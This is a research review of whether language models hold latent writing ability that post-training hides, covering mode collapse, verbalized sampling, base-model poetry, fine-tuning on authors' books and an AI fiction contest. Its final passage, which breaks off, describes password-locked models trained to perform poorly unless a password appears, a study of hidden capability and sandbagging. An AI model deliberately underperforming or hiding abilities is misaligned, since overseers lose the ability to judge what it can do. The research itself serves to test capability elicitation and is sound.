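Part of this is a preference for a model's own way of writing. Models chose the clinicians' version over their own reply only 10.4 per cent of the time, but chose another model's reply 34.0 per cent of the time. Length was not the main reason, since models still preferred their own replies in 92.8 per cent of pairs of similar length. In 39.4 per cent of cases where a reply lacked practical sources of help, the model defended leaving them out. The experiment cannot show whether the model or the clinician judged better.

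It also does not show why the models left these things out. A model may recognise a good reply but be unable to write one, just as models recognise some facts they cannot recall. When Rein and colleagues gave a model its own description of what was missing, the resulting reply satisfied the item 53.2 per cent of the time. With that hint, the model could therefore produce about half of the missing content, and the rest may have been harder.

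*DistressBench* also shows that models can judge narrow questions well. A panel of three models voted on whether each reply satisfied each item, and Rein and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of three clinicians. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.73 between the panel and individual clinicians and 0.64 between clinicians. Breaking quality into yes-or-no questions can therefore make a judge much more consistent.

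The total score may not measure overall quality. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that it matches clinicians' general opinion of a reply. Longer replies also scored higher, and correcting for length moved the top model from first to seventh. That correction may be too harsh, because useful advice takes more words. Still, searching for the highest total would probably favour long replies whether or not they were better.

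### When a failed search is the judge's failure

If someone searches thousands of poems and finds nothing superb, either the model did not write a superb poem or the judge missed it. Suppose one poem in 1,000 is superb, so that a set of 3,000 very probably includes at least one, and a judge whose scores correlate with quality at r = 0.5 picks ten for a person to read. If scores and quality are normally distributed, each superb poem has only about a 12 per cent chance of being picked, so there is about a 70 per cent chance that the person sees none. The person may then conclude that the model cannot write one.

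In Gekhman and colleagues' work on factual recall, the probe chose a correct answer for only about half of the questions that had one among the samples. Checking its choices against a list of known answers revealed these errors. No such list exists for poems, and people must first agree on whose opinion defines "superb", since expert and lay readers may disagree.

One way to test the judge is to hide some outputs of known quality among the candidates. *DistressBench* did something like this by setting clinicians' replies beside the models' own, and the models usually rejected the clinicians' replies. For poems, someone could mix in unfamiliar work by good poets and count how often it reaches the final ten. The planted poems should resemble the model's in length and form, or the judge may pick them for those differences rather than for their quality.

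A failed search proves less when the judge misses some of the superb poems. If the judge finds only a fraction s of them, the upper limit on their share of the output after n failures rises from about 3/n to about 3/(n·s). After 3,000 failures with a judge that finds 12 per cent of superb poems, the limit is about one in 120 instead of one in 1,000.

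## How preference training narrows style in stories and pictures

A search for a superb poem can also fail because training has made superb poems rarer. A base model imitates the whole range of writing in its training text. Preference training, a common part of post-training, often leads to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical forms. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked for stories that begin "Without a goodbye". In all three of the answers they print from ordinary prompting, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. If the base model would sometimes have written a better story, that story is now a latent output.

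### How raters' taste becomes a model's habit

In preference training, developers first show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer x a score, r(x). Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best balance between the two is

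p_tuned(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this.

Suppose a base model can write just three stories, and the reward model scores the familiar one highest. The table gives each story's probability, in per cent, under a strong and a weak penalty.

| Story | Reward | Base model | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
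| Familiar | 2.0 | 50 | 78 | 95.1 |
| Slightly unusual | 1.5 | 30 | 17 | 4.7 |
| Strange | 1.0 | 20 | 4 | 0.3 |

Drawing 14 samples from the base model gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing the strange story at least once. With the weakly penalised model, the same chance takes about 1,170 samples. The trained model can still produce the story, but few people would draw enough samples to find it.

This would do no harm if the reward measured only quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that it also measures familiarity, because people tend to like text that is easy to read and fits what they expect. They write the reward as

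r(x) = q(x) + a · log p_base(x),

where q(x) is the answer's true quality and a is the extra credit that raters give to typical text. Substituting this into the first formula gives

p_tuned(x) ∝ p_base(x)^(1 + a/β) · exp(q(x)/β).

The last factor is the same for all equally good stories, so training raises the base model's probabilities for them to a power greater than 1. With a power of 4, three equally good stories that began with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would end at 87, 11 and 2 per cent. Power sampling is designed to draw from the same kind of distribution.

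To test whether a is above zero, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct in HelpSteer, a public set of ratings. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, and the estimates of a were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that they are biased toward it, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. HelpSteer is also limited evidence about fiction. The small trained judges that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested on stories showed no strong preference for predictable ones.

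Repetition is also hard for raters to notice. Someone comparing two stories about Elara can pick the better one without knowing that the model has written a thousand others. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen argues that the problem persists partly because preference training improves the typical answer, which everyone sees, while the loss of variety is visible only across many outputs.

Preference training is not the only cause of narrower style. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from a 70-billion-weight Llama model at several stages of training, using a score based on how much the poems differ in meaning. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered this to 20.8, and preference training then lowered it to 10.8, so each stage roughly halved the score. Which stage reduces variety more differs between model families, according to earlier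 work that Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) review in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that even the markers separating a user's turn from the assistant's make stories more alike, and that raising the temperature does not undo this.

### Base and tuned models as writers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model with two post-trained versions of it. Each model wrote four-line poems on everyday topics. For each of four topics, the researchers took five random poems from each model and had crowd workers compare them in pairs. In separate groups of comparisons, workers chose the more original poem, the more pleasant poem or the one they preferred. The table gives the number of topics on which each model wrote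 the winning poem.

| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model won all four originality contests, which would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if all three models were equally likely to win. Its winning poem about coffee describes caffeine molecules dancing through the brain's receptors, while the tuned models wrote about rich aromas and the morning. But workers did not like the base model's poems much, giving them a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models. Across all the poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model trained on these workers' choices would therefore have favoured pleasant poems and given little weight to originality.

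Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the openings of published stories and compared the author's next sentence with one of the same length written by the model. Each model then scored both sentences for surprise, using the same measure as Nik Khah and Bahreini. For *New Yorker* stories, the author's sentences were 2.1 to 2.3 times as surprising as the model's own for base models, and 2.1 to 3.9 times as surprising for models tuned to follow instructions. Post-training hardly changed the ratio for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small, but raised it from 2.2 to 3.9 for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

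Much of the gap between models and professionals thus exists before post-training. The ratio is also biased, because a model's own sentences are ones to which it assigns high probability, so any writer with different habits will look surprising, whether good or bad. To reduce this bias, Sui relies more on a second measure, how much the story so far raises the probability of the next sentence. The models' sentences were more predictable than the professionals' on that measure too. But post-training widened the gap for only seven of the 11 models with versions from before and after post-training, and narrowed it for three. The evidence that post-training makes prose more predictable is therefore good for some model families and weak for others.

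### Repeated names

Repetition is easy to count in characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. With an ordinary prompt, a model's most frequent name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average, and two characters picked at random from its stories shared a name 7.3 per cent of the time. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most common names in all four languages. Leo is also the most common name in the French birth register, but it accounts for only 0.7 per cent of births, compared with 16.6 per cent of characters in the French stories.

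The same models also overuse phrases such as "a shimmer of light" and intensifiers such as "profoundly". At least some of these patterns come from the examples used in fine-tuning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Asking a model to avoid clichéd names made no clear difference. Banning its 20 most frequent names worked better, but other names became frequent in their place. Gemma 3, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times. The models also began to invent names, and the share of English names found in official registers fell from 52 to 20 per cent.

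This result supports a warning Branwen gave in a comment on the forum Hacker News about a method for removing verbal tics. Branwen argued that suppressing phrases such as "it's not X but Y" treats a symptom. The ideas may be just as repetitive, and readers find the repetition harder to notice without the tics.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling is an attempt to recover the lost variety with a prompt alone. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability, and can add that every probability should be below 0.10. This might work, Zhang and colleagues argue, because a tuned model's most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke. If the request is for a range of jokes with probabilities, a typical reply has to contain different jokes, in something like the proportions of the original training text. To check this,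 they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, and its average answers closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

For the prompt "Without a goodbye", the method produced a story about a curt email from an old friend, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. The prompt mentions none of these things and the weights do not change, so the tuned model must still have been able to write all three.

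Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised the automatic variety score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In the 70-billion-weight Llama model, it kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety after preference training, while ordinary prompting kept less than a quarter. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), with these averages:

| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers at once | Five answers with probabilities |
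|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once, but for poems and stories the probabilities seem to have mattered more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage in the probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o scored 92.8 per cent for coverage when asked to list every answer it could, and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the scores were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent.

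Mozo Quesada and colleagues adapted the method to names. Their program has the model write a story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities. The program then picks one set. This reduced shared names by 89 per cent on average. When the program also rejected names that had already become common, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent.

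### Whether more variety means better work

None of these figures shows that the outputs improved. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a 25.7 per cent gain in human evaluation, which is the rise in people's ratings of how varied the poems were, from 1.90 to 2.39. The quality scores came from a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not from people. They were somewhat lower for the basic method than for ordinary prompting, though the gap was smaller with larger models. Versions with a reasoning step or several turns raised the quality scores of the larger models. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports a clearer loss of quality with the basic method, with its judge's score falling from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4, although the responses were more varied.

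Readers did not clearly prefer the stories with more varied names either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked three people, including one of the researchers, to compare 12 pairs of stories without knowing which method produced each story. They found the new method's names more natural in six of the eight pairs on which a majority chose a side, but the ordinary story more creative in seven of ten. Either result could easily be due to chance.

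Surprise is a poor guide to quality as well. Sui scored passages with a model trained on expert writers' preferences and found that the scores correlated only weakly with surprise, at 0.07 for the authors' text and 0.11 for the models'. If the 0.11 correlation also held among continuations of the same story, picking the most surprising of 1,000 would improve quality by about a third of a standard deviation, which is less than a perfect judge would gain by picking the better of two.

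In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) identified weights that matter more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for ones such as "Be precise", and made those weights slightly larger. They supplied no examples of good answers, so the ideas came from the model. In a study with 720 raters, the altered models' suggestions for using everyday objects were more original (by 0.36 standard deviations on average) and more surprising (by 0.43), but less useful.

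A model can even be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues compared four post-trained models with people by measuring how similar two answers to the same question tend to be. On surveys, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people did. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs were more varied than people's. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below. Variety is still valuable in itself when someone needs a whole collection, such as a set of practice problems. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 1,000 generated mathematics questions, the models' average test score was 36.1 per cent when the questions came from verbalized sampling and 30.6 per cent when they were requested one at a time.

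A base model's wider range helps someone who wants one excellent story only if they can search through many stories and recognise the best. Suppose a tuned model's stories have an average quality of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the base model's average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. A single story from the tuned model is usually better. If a perfect judge picks the best of 1,000 from each, the base model's story has an expected quality of 8.4, compared with 7.6 for the tuned model's. But if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the tuned model's story is still better on average, at 6.8 compared with 6.4.

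A fair test would therefore draw the same number of outputs from each model, spend the same effort on choosing the best, and have people rate those without knowing which model produced them. West and Potts came closest to this, but they had only five short poems per model on each topic.

### The case for base models

In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Branwen argues that people who judge language models by chatbots greatly underestimate them as writers. Branwen reasons that if a chatbot still writes passable prose after so much training to be bland, the underlying model must be much better. Branwen points out that GPT-3's fiction from June 2020 still reads well, although GPT-4 is far better at programming. Some of the chatbots' failures also look like side effects of training. ChatGPT kept rhyming when people asked for unrhymed verse, and several researchers wrongly concluded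 that language models could not write it. Branwen suggests that an openly available base model, combined with a search that rewards novelty, might suddenly produce much better fiction.

The rhyming example is persuasive because it concerns a specific ability that the training plausibly suppressed. The general argument is weaker, because a lower bound does not show how far the base model exceeds it, and post-training may have made stories more coherent as well as more alike. Branwen also hand-picked the GPT-3 samples worth showing. Newer base models may have less to offer than GPT-3 did, since Branwen notes that even models without preference training now imitate ChatGPT, whose text is all over the internet.

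The low preference ratings in West and Potts's study are limited evidence against base models, because Branwen blames the blandness on crowd workers' taste, and West and Potts say there is no concrete evidence that such preferences track artistic merit. Ratings by experienced readers would be better evidence. The experiments so far support the claim that base models write more original poems, but don't show that those poems are better.

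### Old and new pictures from the same prompts

People make a similar complaint about image generators. In *Coarse is Better* (2025), the programmer and essayist Fernando Borretti compares favourite pictures from 2022 with images that Nano Banana Pro, a much newer Google generator, made from the same prompts. Six of the seven comparisons use Midjourney v2 and one uses DALL-E 2. Borretti concludes that the new models are much better at making images but "infinitely worse at making art".

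One prompt is for a "Portrait of Ada Lovelace by Dante Gabriel Rossetti, 1859, auctioned by Christie's". Midjourney produced a loosely painted woman against a circle of dark green. Nano Banana Pro produced a photograph of a framed, conventional portrait hanging in a gallery, with an auction book on a table. Another prompt is for a John William Waterhouse painting of the burning of the city of Merv, "from the British Museum". Midjourney's older picture shows a woman surrounded by flames and black water. It has little to do with Merv, but to Borretti it looks like a Waterhouse. Nano Banana Pro's newer picture shows a painting of horsemen on a museum wall.

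Borretti's explanation is that vagueness and mistakes leave room for the viewer's imagination, while a precise picture can be seen only one way. That may be true of these pictures, but comparing them cannot show that preference training caused the difference, or even that the new generator is worse at art.

The generators differ in far more than preference training. They come from different companies, were trained on different data, and process prompts differently. Commenters on the essay's Hacker News thread pointed out that older generators blended all the words of a prompt into a general impression, so "British Museum" made a picture look like something from a museum. Newer generators follow the prompt's grammar and show a museum.

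Borretti also wrote the prompts for older generators, where phrases such as "trending on ArtStation" (a site where artists post their work) were tricks for getting more attractive pictures. Borretti changed two of the prompts. Removing the ArtStation phrase from a request for a futurist painting brought little improvement, and asking for a street scene to be "coarse, impressionistic, vague" gave something "somewhat better" but still drab. One participant in the discussion blamed Borretti's prompting and posted new versions of both pictures made with adapted prompts, but nobody rated them blind. Two short retries are not enough to show that the generator cannot make better pictures.

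Selection may matter most, because the old pictures come from a collection of Borretti's best, made over a period when Borretti used up a full quota every day, while most of the new ones seem to be single attempts. For the DALL-E 2 prompt, Borretti shows four old pictures and one new one. If both generators were equally good, the best of 20 pictures from one would beat a single picture from the other 20 times out of 21, and would win all seven comparisons about 71 per cent of the time. The judge had also chosen the old pictures and knew which pictures were old.

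### Having the new model describe the old picture

In the same discussion, Branwen proposed a test to distinguish bad prompting from mode collapse. Nano Banana Pro works with a language model that can describe pictures, so someone could have it describe one of Borretti's favourites and then draw a new picture from that description. Branwen argues that if the new picture recovers the old look, the original prompt was the problem, and that if it doesn't, the failure points to mode collapse. Nobody in the discussion reported trying the test.

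A success would show that the generator can still produce the style when given a better prompt. But the description would include details of the old picture, such as its composition and colours, so the result would not show that the generator could have produced the dark green circle behind Ada Lovelace without being told to. To test whether the style itself is available, someone could remove the subject and layout from the description and apply what remains to new subjects. They would also have to start a fresh session with only the text, since a generator that still has the picture in its context might copy it.

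A failure would be harder to interpret. The description might leave out what made the picture good, as "a woman in a red dress surrounded by flames" leaves out the brushwork. Giving the same description to the old generator, Midjourney v2, would help to check this. If Midjourney v2 recovers the look and the new generator, Nano Banana Pro, does not, the description is probably adequate. Even then, the new generator might never have learned the style, or might need more attempts. Showing that preference training caused the failure would require comparing the same generator before and after that training, with equal numbers of pictures from each version and judges who do not know which version made each picture.

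## Literary prose: prompting against fine-tuning

Blind judging, which the comparisons of old and new pictures lacked, is fairly easy to arrange for short passages of prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked trained writers and language models to imitate the same authors. Readers then chose between the results without knowing their source. Experts usually rejected passages that models wrote from a prompt, but usually preferred those a model wrote after fine-tuning on the author's books. This suggests that the underlying model can write better prose than a chatbot ordinarily produces. But the model may instead have learned a new ability from the large amount of text in those books.

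### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The researchers and five doctoral students of English chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro and Han Kang, and prepared a brief for each. Each brief contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of another passage. For each author, three writers wrote that passage in the author's style, in 200 to 450 words. The writers could choose whom to imitate, had no time limit, and earned $75 per passage.

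GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author, prompted with the same brief. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human passage and one machine passage.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned only GPT-4o, the only one of the three models they could fine-tune through its developer's service. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt, and they trained a separate copy of it for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's text. They left the passage they would use for the test out of the training data. Each copy then wrote one passage, which they paired with each of the three human imitations of that author, making 90 pairs.

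Three experts and five lay readers compared each pair, and the majority decided. The experts came from the same 28 writers and never judged their own work. The lay readers came from a group of 131 college-educated people from Britain and the United States. Readers saw only the two passages when judging quality, but also saw the original when judging fidelity to the author's style.

For Marilynne Robinson, the human and fine-tuned model's versions both include a berry, a character called Sylvie who disappears, and a statue contrasted with Lot's wife. The human version begins "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment," and the model's begins "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." An expert who preferred the model's version praised the rhythm of its repeated images.

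The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the majority preferred the machine's passage.

| Question and judges | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, experts | 17.3 | 62.2 |
| Quality, lay readers | 56.0 | 68.9 |
| Fidelity, experts | 28.0 | 81.1 |
| Fidelity, lay readers | 47.3 | 80.0 |

The prompting column combines three models. GPT-4o did worse than the average of the three with the experts, winning only 12 per cent of its comparisons on quality. Fine-tuning raised that rate about fivefold.

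A difference in the authors does not seem to explain the change. A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), compared prompting with fine-tuning for the same 30 authors. After fine-tuning, readers chose the machine's writing more often for 24 of the authors when judging quality and for 29 when judging fidelity. Most of these readers were not experts, however.

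The evidence that fine-tuning made GPT-4o a better writer than the trained humans is weaker. The 62.2 per cent is 56 of 90 pairs, and the 90 pairs contain only 30 machine passages, each used three times. When Chakrabarty and colleagues counted individual judgements instead of majority votes, experts preferred the machine passages for quality 58 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval equivalent to about 52 to 63 per cent. That interval accounts for repeated judgements by the same reader, but not for the repeated passages.

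Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that the writers may also have been poor mimics. The writers worked from 20 excerpts and whatever they had read before, while the fine-tuned model had trained on about 583 times as much text as the brief contained. Nobody compared the model's prose with the original authors' own, because readers might have recognised the originals or found them online. The results for prompting are also dated, since all three models come from 2024.

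### Expert and lay readers

Lay readers tended to prefer the machine's prose for quality in both conditions, but they were almost evenly divided on fidelity until the model was fine-tuned. Taken alone, their 56 per cent preference for prompted prose could be due to chance. The companion paper gives better evidence, because 19 general readers from a pool of 516 judged each pair. They chose the machine's passage for quality about 57 per cent of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in the *New York Times*, in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's writing.

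Whether fine-tuning brought out better prose therefore depends on the reader. It completely changed the result among experts, but made no significant difference to how often GPT-4o won on quality among lay readers, because they already liked what it wrote from a prompt.

Lay readers and experts seem to have judged different things. Lay readers tended to reward passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, quoted more of the text, and discussed the narrator's point of view and how the imagery worked. They often found the same fault independently. For example, two objected that an imitation of Annie Ernaux explained too much.

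Experts also agreed with each other far more than lay readers did. On quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for the prompted pairs and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, while the lay readers' values for the two questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.22. Lay readers may have varied tastes, but with so little agreement, the majority view of five is weak evidence of what a sixth would prefer.

Agreement among experts does not prove that they chose the better literature. In interviews after the study, one writer worried that they had looked "primarily for just readability". Someone comparing ten pairs of short passages may well favour polish, which models are good at, over originality.

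### Whether the books taught or revealed

The case that fine-tuning taught GPT-4o to write this way rests on how much text it supplied. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost per author at $81, which at their assumed price of $25 per million tokens implies about three million tokens of training, including any repeated passes through the books. An author's complete works contain thousands of examples of how that author opens a scene or ends a paragraph. A model could learn a good deal from them even if its earlier training had included none of the author's work.

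But GPT-4o had probably already been trained on work by most of these authors. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models on Haruki Murakami's novels, using a very similar training task. The models then reproduced long stretches of books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Murakami's novels do not contain that text, so it must already have been in the weights. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had a comparable effect in a test on Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, while training on machine-written stories had very little effect.

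Liu and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The base model reproduced a good deal of the books, the post-trained version reproduced almost nothing, and fine-tuning on Murakami restored most of what had disappeared. Fine-tuning can therefore undo some of the effects of post-training on what a model produces. This makes it plausible that fine-tuning restored literary skill in the same way, but doesn't show that it did, because reciting a book is a different ability from writing a good new passage.

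Memorised text also complicates the original experiment. Chakrabarty and Dhillon kept each test passage out of the fine-tuning data, but they could not remove it from GPT-4o's earlier training. A model that had partly memorised the original would have an advantage over a writer who had never read it. They checked for copying with a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It ranged from about 0.16 to 0.23, where 1 would mean identical texts. This makes extensive copying unlikely, but the model could still have reproduced an image or the order of a thought in different words.

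Fine-tuning may have improved quality partly by removing the habits of a chatbot. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. In the comparisons that used prompted passages, experts were much less likely to choose passages with high detection scores, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. If preference training had narrowed GPT-4o's style through mode collapse, training on almost any good prose might have widened it again.

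The amount of training text had almost no correlation with how much readers' preferences shifted, although the largest of the 30 authors' sets of books was roughly 12 times the size of the smallest. If the model had been learning to write from scratch, one would expect more text to help more. But even the smallest set was large, and the model may have learned all it could from each author well before reaching the end of the text. Prolific authors may also be harder to imitate for other reasons, which could hide a benefit from more text.

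With prompting alone, GPT-4o won 12 per cent of its quality comparisons, so it could already write some passages that experts preferred to a trained writer's. If each attempt independently had a 12 per cent chance of winning, eight attempts would include at least one winner 64 per cent of the time, about the same as a single attempt after fine-tuning. The wins probably cluster on authors who are easy to imitate or on weak human passages, so matching fine-tuning would take more attempts, and an expert would have to pick out the winner. Chakrabarty and Dhillon took only one passage per prompt, so their experiment does not measure how much of the gain could have come from generating several passages and choosing the best.

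### An author the model has never read

A better test would include authors whose work was not in the model's earlier training. Researchers could use unpublished manuscripts, or books by new writers published after that training ended. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on an unfamiliar author and another on a famous one, using the same amount of text for each, and repeat the blind comparisons for several authors of each kind.

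If experts found imitations of authors absent from the model's pretraining data just as faithful, the model must have learned those styles from the fine-tuning text or the brief, and prompting alone would show how much the brief contributed. If fine-tuning helped far less with these authors, pretraining probably explains much of the original result. Few new writers have a complete body of work, but the weak effect of corpus size suggests that one or two books each might be enough.

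Testing quality requires a further comparison, because training on an unfamiliar author could also break the model's chatbot habits. The researchers could ask the copy trained on the unfamiliar author to imitate Atwood. If experts much preferred the result to what the model wrote from a prompt alone, the training text could not have taught it Atwood's style. The model would have known that style already, and the training would have made it easier to produce. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test for memorised text, training on one author and testing on others.

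Neither test shows whether a model can write a good story of its own. The briefs specified what happens in each passage, so neither the people nor the models had to invent a plot. A 450-word passage also leaves little room for structure or for a character to change. *AutoFiction*, a research platform that hosts 41 AI-written books, was a response to this gap, because short tests provide little evidence of whether models can write a whole book.

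### The Unslop contest

The company Hyperstition ran the 2026 Unslop contest to see how good a model's fiction could get without human editing. "Slop" is a common insult for careless AI-generated work. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results* (2026) quoted the rules, which required complete stories of 500 to 10,000 words, with no prose written by a person and no editing afterwards. Entrants also had to submit all the prompts and programs they had used.

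The rules allowed much more than writing a story from a single prompt, which is how another commenter described the contest. D. Bohdan, a finalist, built a scaffold that took human input only at the start and then had the model generate, rank and select ideas over several stages. The contest therefore tested what models could write with a good deal of automated search and planning.

More than a hundred people applied to the contest. In a message that Horst quotes in *Machining Friction*, the organisers told semifinalists that they had cut a hundred people in a first round and more in a second. Branwen's *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory* lists 12 files of stories from the semifinal and six from the final. The organisers bought each semifinalist a subscription to Claude, or to another model on request.

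Horst's entry began with the theory that the problem with AI fiction is its replaceable parts. One example was the line "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts", from a ChatGPT story that OpenAI's chief executive had published. ChatGPT generated 11 alternatives, such as "a chorus of echoes" and "a republic of voices", and Horst thought any of them would have worked as well. Horst planned a scaffold that would make later sentences depend on earlier ones and force the model to keep revising.

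People still contributed much to the results. In *Notes on building a fiction machine*, Horst reports that two of six complete runs produced good stories, and that the better one was submitted to the contest. Another finalist, writing on the forum The Motte, described dozens of rounds of adjustment and said that giving the model a large collection of the finalist's own writing made the difference. Like Chakrabarty and Dhillon's fine-tuning, that collection could have taught the model a new style or merely led it to use one it could already produce.

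The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* (2026) quotes Branwen, who co-wrote an account of the results, on the best entries: "I am not upset to have spent my time reading them." Branwen added that careful editing could make them good enough to reread. This is modest praise from someone who argues that people underestimate models as writers. It does not settle that argument, because the default model was a post-trained assistant, and Branwen had proposed searching the outputs of a base model.

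### Stories that read as allegories of AI

Branwen was most struck that many of the stories could be read as allegories of life as a chatbot, often with the moral that AIs should have more freedom. Nobody had asked for this theme, and most judges had not noticed it while reading the semifinalists. The stories otherwise varied widely, from urban horror to martial-arts comedy and fairy tales.

One of Branwen's examples is "The Tallyman", about a supernatural debt collector. The collector speaks like a clerk, follows rules it cannot break, and seems to regret what they require. "I cannot take less than I am owed," it tells a debtor. In the discussion that networked started, one reader found the parallel with a chatbot obvious. Another accepted the parallel but could not find the moral. A third saw no allegory and suggested that Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half of the same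 stories.

The sceptics have a point, since Branwen noticed the pattern after reading the stories, and creatures bound by strict rules are common in human fantasy too. A fairer test would mix the entries with human stories of the same kinds and ask readers who had not heard the theory what each one was about. Even if the pattern is real, it might be specific to Claude, which most entrants probably used. Some prompts may also have encouraged it. Horst, for example, planned to give the model a collection of theory and research about AI.

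Branwen suggests that the models' bias towards a few themes pulls a story towards them over many small steps, even when the prompts succeed in varying its style and setting. This would resemble what happened when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the names a model used most and other names took their place.

### Readers who were not persuaded

Many readers thought the stories were poor. The winner, "The June", is about a man who turns his experiences into food, and its opening includes the line "That night I lay down in the dark and ate the day." One Hacker News reader stopped reading a third of the way through because of the metaphors. Another compared the entries with recent stories in the magazines *Clarkesworld* and *Granta* and found the human prose more specific, with far fewer figures of speech.

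Readers on The Motte made similar complaints. One thought the prompting and scaffolding were little better than asking a model for a story once. Another objected to three metaphors in a row describing the taste of nothing, and thought AI fiction had not improved since GPT-4 appeared in 2023. The Common Reader, after starting on the entries, described them as not slop but not especially good either, and noted that ChatGPT had rated them very highly. If that is typical, entrants who relied on a model to choose between drafts may have selected for qualities that people disliked.

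These opinions are hard to weigh because everyone knew that a machine had written the stories. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concealed this from their judges because knowing it can bias people's reactions. People who comment on such a contest are also unlikely to be typical readers. A test of whether the scaffolds helped could have experienced readers blindly rate a mix of the finalists, published stories of similar length, and stories that the same models wrote from a one-line prompt.

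In May 2026, WIRED, as summarised on longform.social, reported allegations that AI had written all or part of three regional winners' stories for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, based on results from Pangram. Even if the allegations are correct, the stories are weak evidence of what a model can write without a person's help, because outsiders don't know how they were prompted, chosen or rewritten.

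## Telling whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

A model fine-tuned on an author's books imitates that author better, but nobody can say how much of the skill it already had. The same doubt applies to almost any gain from fine-tuning. Researchers can remove the doubt by hiding an ability in a model themselves, so that they know it is there, and measuring how much training it takes to bring it out. They can also keep a subject out of a model's training and then measure how much training it takes to teach it. These measurements give reference points for judging ordinary models, where nobody knows in advance whether an ability is already present.

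### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. In the programming experiment, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model imitated the poor solutions of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, whenever the password was missing. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password, to see how much of the hidden performance came back.

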